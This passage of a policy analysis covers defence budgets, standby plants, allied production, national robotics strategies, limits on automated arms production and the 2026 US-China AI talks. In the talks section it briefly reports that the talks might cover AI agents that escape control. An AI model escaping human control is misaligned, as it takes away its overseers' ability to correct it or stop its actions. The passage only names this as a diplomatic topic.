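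The Trump administration's request for the 2027 budget year includes $113.1 billion to expand the defence industrial base, $53.6 billion for drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This money is in a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Senate appropriators would rather fund weapons through the annual budget, and their bill has $47.2 billion for munitions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time payments alone will not fix either weapons stocks or factories. That fits Loidolt's finding that regular orders keep suppliers ready to expand.

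Congress had not settled any of this by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats are about to take control of both houses and that the risk of a year-long stopgap budget has risen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has found that the Pentagon needs an overarching munitions plan, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

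### Ways to prepare without choosing

A government can pay for standby plants that it uses only in an emergency. Suppose a plant cost $100 million, half of it for equipment. The plant would lose $6 million to $12 million of its value each year at the rates of wear in Binder's model, though an idle plant would wear out more slowly. Keeping the workers is harder, as the Army learned when it reordered the Stinger.

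Conversion plans are much cheaper, because civilian customers pay for the plant until the state needs it. In 2025 the Franco-German tank maker KNDS agreed to take over a railway carriage factory in Görlitz, in eastern Germany, to make parts for tanks and other armoured vehicles, and planned to take on about half of the 700 workers. A government could look in advance for civilian plants that could make military goods, and pay each one to make a trial batch. This option fits the third view best, since it is most useful to countries that already have a lot of civilian industry.

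Simple weapon designs are useful on all four views. A weapon with fewer parts needs fewer skilled workers today and would be easier for robots to assemble later. The American company Anduril says that its Barracuda-500 cruise missile has half as many parts as comparable missiles and that workers can assemble it with fewer than ten common tools. The Taiwanese institute that plans to build it under licence expects a price of about $216,000, roughly a tenth of what a Tomahawk costs. But the Barracuda's warhead also weighs about a tenth as much, and its range is much shorter. Ten small missiles may do more damage than one large missile to trucks and radars, but less to a bunker.

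Stockpiling parts is a cheap way to get through the first years of an embargo. Making a million humanoids a year for two years would take 8,000 tonnes of magnets. At $80 a kilogram, the magnets would cost $640 million, or about 1 percent of the price of the robots at $30,000 each. A government could also store the metals and decide later what to make from them. South Korea set a target in 2023 to hold enough critical minerals for 100 days, up from 54. That would cover a short dispute but not the years it takes to build a refinery.

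Quicker permits cost the government little money, but local residents lose some of their ability to object. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that national authorities decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days. New power stations are far more expensive, but electricity takes longer to double than any other important industry in Binder's model, so waiting for demand could waste years. China added more than 350 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024 alone. More electricity would also be useful under more than one forecast, because data centres need it as much as factories do. If neither AI nor robots took off, other customers could still use most of it.

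### Production shared among allies

Together, the United States and its allies can start with far more industry than the United States has alone. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan already builds about 30 Patriot interceptors a year under an American licence. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the company could double its output but couldn't get enough seekers, the parts that guide the missiles to their targets, from Boeing. A second assembly plant adds little if both plants are short of the same part, so allies would have to expand the supply of parts as well. Allies may be able to contribute more in shipbuilding. Defense Daily reported that a nominee for a senior Navy post told senators a foreign shipbuilder should start a new American yard for frigates.

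Sharing production among allies has two drawbacks. Any ally can refuse to deliver in a war it wants to stay out of. A supply chain spread over several countries is also slower than a cluster like Shenzhen's, as Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, said at a robotics conference in Washington in October.

American policy is also working against America's allies. Understanding Robots' *Seven takeaways from the SCSP AI+ Robotics summit* quotes a congressional aide as saying that the FCC's listing of foreign robots treats "Canada and China similarly". Some members of Congress want to exempt NATO countries, but that would leave out Japan and South Korea, which have some of the strongest robot industries outside China.

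### Robotics strategies outside China

South Korea has gone furthest with subsidies for robot makers. Under its January 2024 plan, the country aims for more than 3 trillion won (over $2 billion) of public and private investment by 2030 and a million robots in use. It also aims to raise the domestic share of key parts from 44 to 80 percent, which matters more for security than the number of robots. South Korea already has 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, compared with 307 in the United States and 166 in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

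Britain has industry proposals but no full plan. A report covered by Robotics & Automation News (2026) calls for a government action plan and cites an estimate that robots could add up to £150 billion to the economy over ten years.

The United States has not adopted a national robotics strategy. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* calls it one of the few leading industrial nations without a centralised strategy. Several federal departments share the work, and *Understanding Robots* notes that no single person or agency is responsible for getting more robots into use.

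The bills in Congress would create only a commission to recommend a strategy. Representative Jay Obernolte and two colleagues introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House in February, and four senators introduced a Senate version on 4 June. Both went to committee. On 2 November Legal 500 still listed the legislation as introduced, and the bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

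The bill gives the commission two years to deliver its final report, so even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the strategy would not arrive until 2029. That would be soon enough if the transition is slow, but an economy that doubles every year would have doubled twice by then.

Obernolte also tried a faster route in June, when he offered an amendment to the annual defence bill (Obernolte, 2026) for a 12-member commission on military robotics that would report within 18 months. He proposed to pay for it with $2 million from research on ground robots. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in November, and it may not include the amendment.

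Private groups are ahead of Congress. The Special Competitive Studies Project has set up its own commission and plans to publish the final report in March 2027 (SCSP, 2026). The Association for Advancing Automation, the main American trade group, wants a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a rule that the government buy American robots. Its members would receive much of the money from these measures. *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes the association's president as saying that every day without a strategy could put the country further behind.

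Subsidies make the most sense if robots improve through use, as Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, argued at the October conference. If he is right, paying the first customers could do more good than funding another laboratory. But these subsidies could also waste a lot of money if the robots aren't ready, as China's planners already fear. Nobody at the conference seemed to expect robots to replace human labour completely, although Understanding Robots raised the possibility that speakers were unwilling to say so in public. American planning for robots therefore rests mostly on the third and fourth views, with very little allowance for the first.

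### Limits on automated arms production

Governments could also try to make a production race less dangerous. They could cap the number of weapons each side makes, give notice of large new plants, or share the gains so that a state has less to fear from falling behind. A cap is useful only if each side can check that the other is complying, which is hard when the same factories make civilian and military robots.

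The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a good test because it put inspectors at a factory gate. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, was allowed to keep making a longer-range missile with a very similar first stage. So for 13 years American inspectors lived beside the plant, checked every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, and could X-ray missiles in their canisters. Votkinsk also made washing machines, but the inspectors could ignore those because their crates were too small to hold a 16-metre missile.

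The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which is smaller and much easier to hide than an SS-20 ballistic missile. The permanent inspections in Russia had covered only the missile plant at Votkinsk, and they had ended in 2001.

Robot factories would be hard to police for the same reasons that cruise missiles were. Their products are small and numerous, and inspectors could not tell which were for military use. Limits on automated production would therefore work for some products but not others.

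| Possible rule | What inspectors could check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of new plants above a set size | Satellite images, power lines, building permits | Good |
| Cap on large missiles, interceptors or submarines | Exits of the few plants and yards that assemble them | Fair, with inspectors on site |
| Cap on military explosives and warheads | Chemical plants and filling lines | Fair, though some explosives have civilian uses |
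| Cap on small drones or humanoids | Nothing that separates civilian from military ones | Poor |
| Ban on using AI to run arms plants | Software, which the owner can change after a visit | Poor |

Counting explosives would also be better than counting drones because civilian plants could quickly make drones for a state that left a treaty. Suppose the treaty allowed the state a million attack drones a year, while its civilian plants made 20 million drones a year for farmers and photographers. Those plants could make a year's quota in under three weeks. But the drones would still need warheads, and a state that had kept to a limit on explosives would not have enough of them.

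Advance notice of new plants is the easiest rule to agree on, because each side can already see most large construction sites. If a rival had announced a plant two years before it opened, leaders would have less reason to panic when satellites spotted it, even if they didn't know what it was for. The rule would not cover a state that expanded production inside existing buildings or used AI to double a plant's output there.

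Sharing the gains would address the motive for a preventive attack. In the earlier example, when each side lost 0.1 by fighting, the declining state did better to attack before its rival's output reached four times its own. If the rival handed over an eighth of its production capacity, the declining state's later chance of winning would be 30 percent instead of 20, and the rival might then concede just enough to make waiting as good as attacking.

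Any leading state would find it hard to give a rival one factory in eight. Its voters might more readily accept sharing income or medicines, which could also discourage war because both sides would lose the trade if they fought. But the leading state could stop sharing these once it was far enough ahead, whereas it could not easily take back a factory.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

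In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The talks could become a forum for such rules. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that they might cover AI agents that escape control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists or other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added the testing of new models before release to the possible topics, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports.

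Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports Xi's broader position that AI should always remain under human control.

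As far as the public accounts show, the talks have not touched on robots, factories or arms production. A promise that people will decide when to attack does not limit how many weapons a country has. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

The US-China talks are unlikely to reach arms production soon. Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents rather than broad rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved about as much as the relationship allows. He adds that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up.

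The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China and the United States promised an action plan for "strategic stability". Notifying each other of large plants might still fit that plan as a modest measure. It would need some of the same groundwork as the incident channel, since each government would have to make companies report to it, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for which plants to include. Neither government appears to have proposed this.

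### Which options hold up

Simple designs, allied production, and faster permits and power are the safest choices, because each is useful under at least three of the four views and does little harm under the other. Large stocks of weapons and subsidies for robots are riskier. If change is slow, the weapons stay useful but the subsidies may be wasted. If output doubles every year, the weapons soon matter little and the robot makers become essential. A government that can't tell which will happen has a good reason to spend some money on both. The ratings below are rough judgements.

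| Option | Automated production decides | AI lead decides | Today's factories decide | Change is slow | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weapon stocks now | Weak | Weak | Fair | Strong | Designs become obsolete |
| Factories before weapons | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak | Few new weapons in an early war |
| Standby plants and conversion plans | Fair | Fair | Strong | Strong | Idle plants lose their workers |
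| Designs for mass production | Strong | Fair | Strong | Strong | Each weapon does less |
| Stocks of parts | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | They run out fast if output doubles |
| Faster permits and more power | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fair | Power stations are expensive |
| Allied production | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Allies can refuse to deliver |
| Subsidies for robot makers | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak | Robots may not be ready |
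| Notice of large new plants | Strong | Weak | Fair | Weak | It doesn't reveal a plant's purpose |
| Sharing the gains | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | The leader has to give up some strength |
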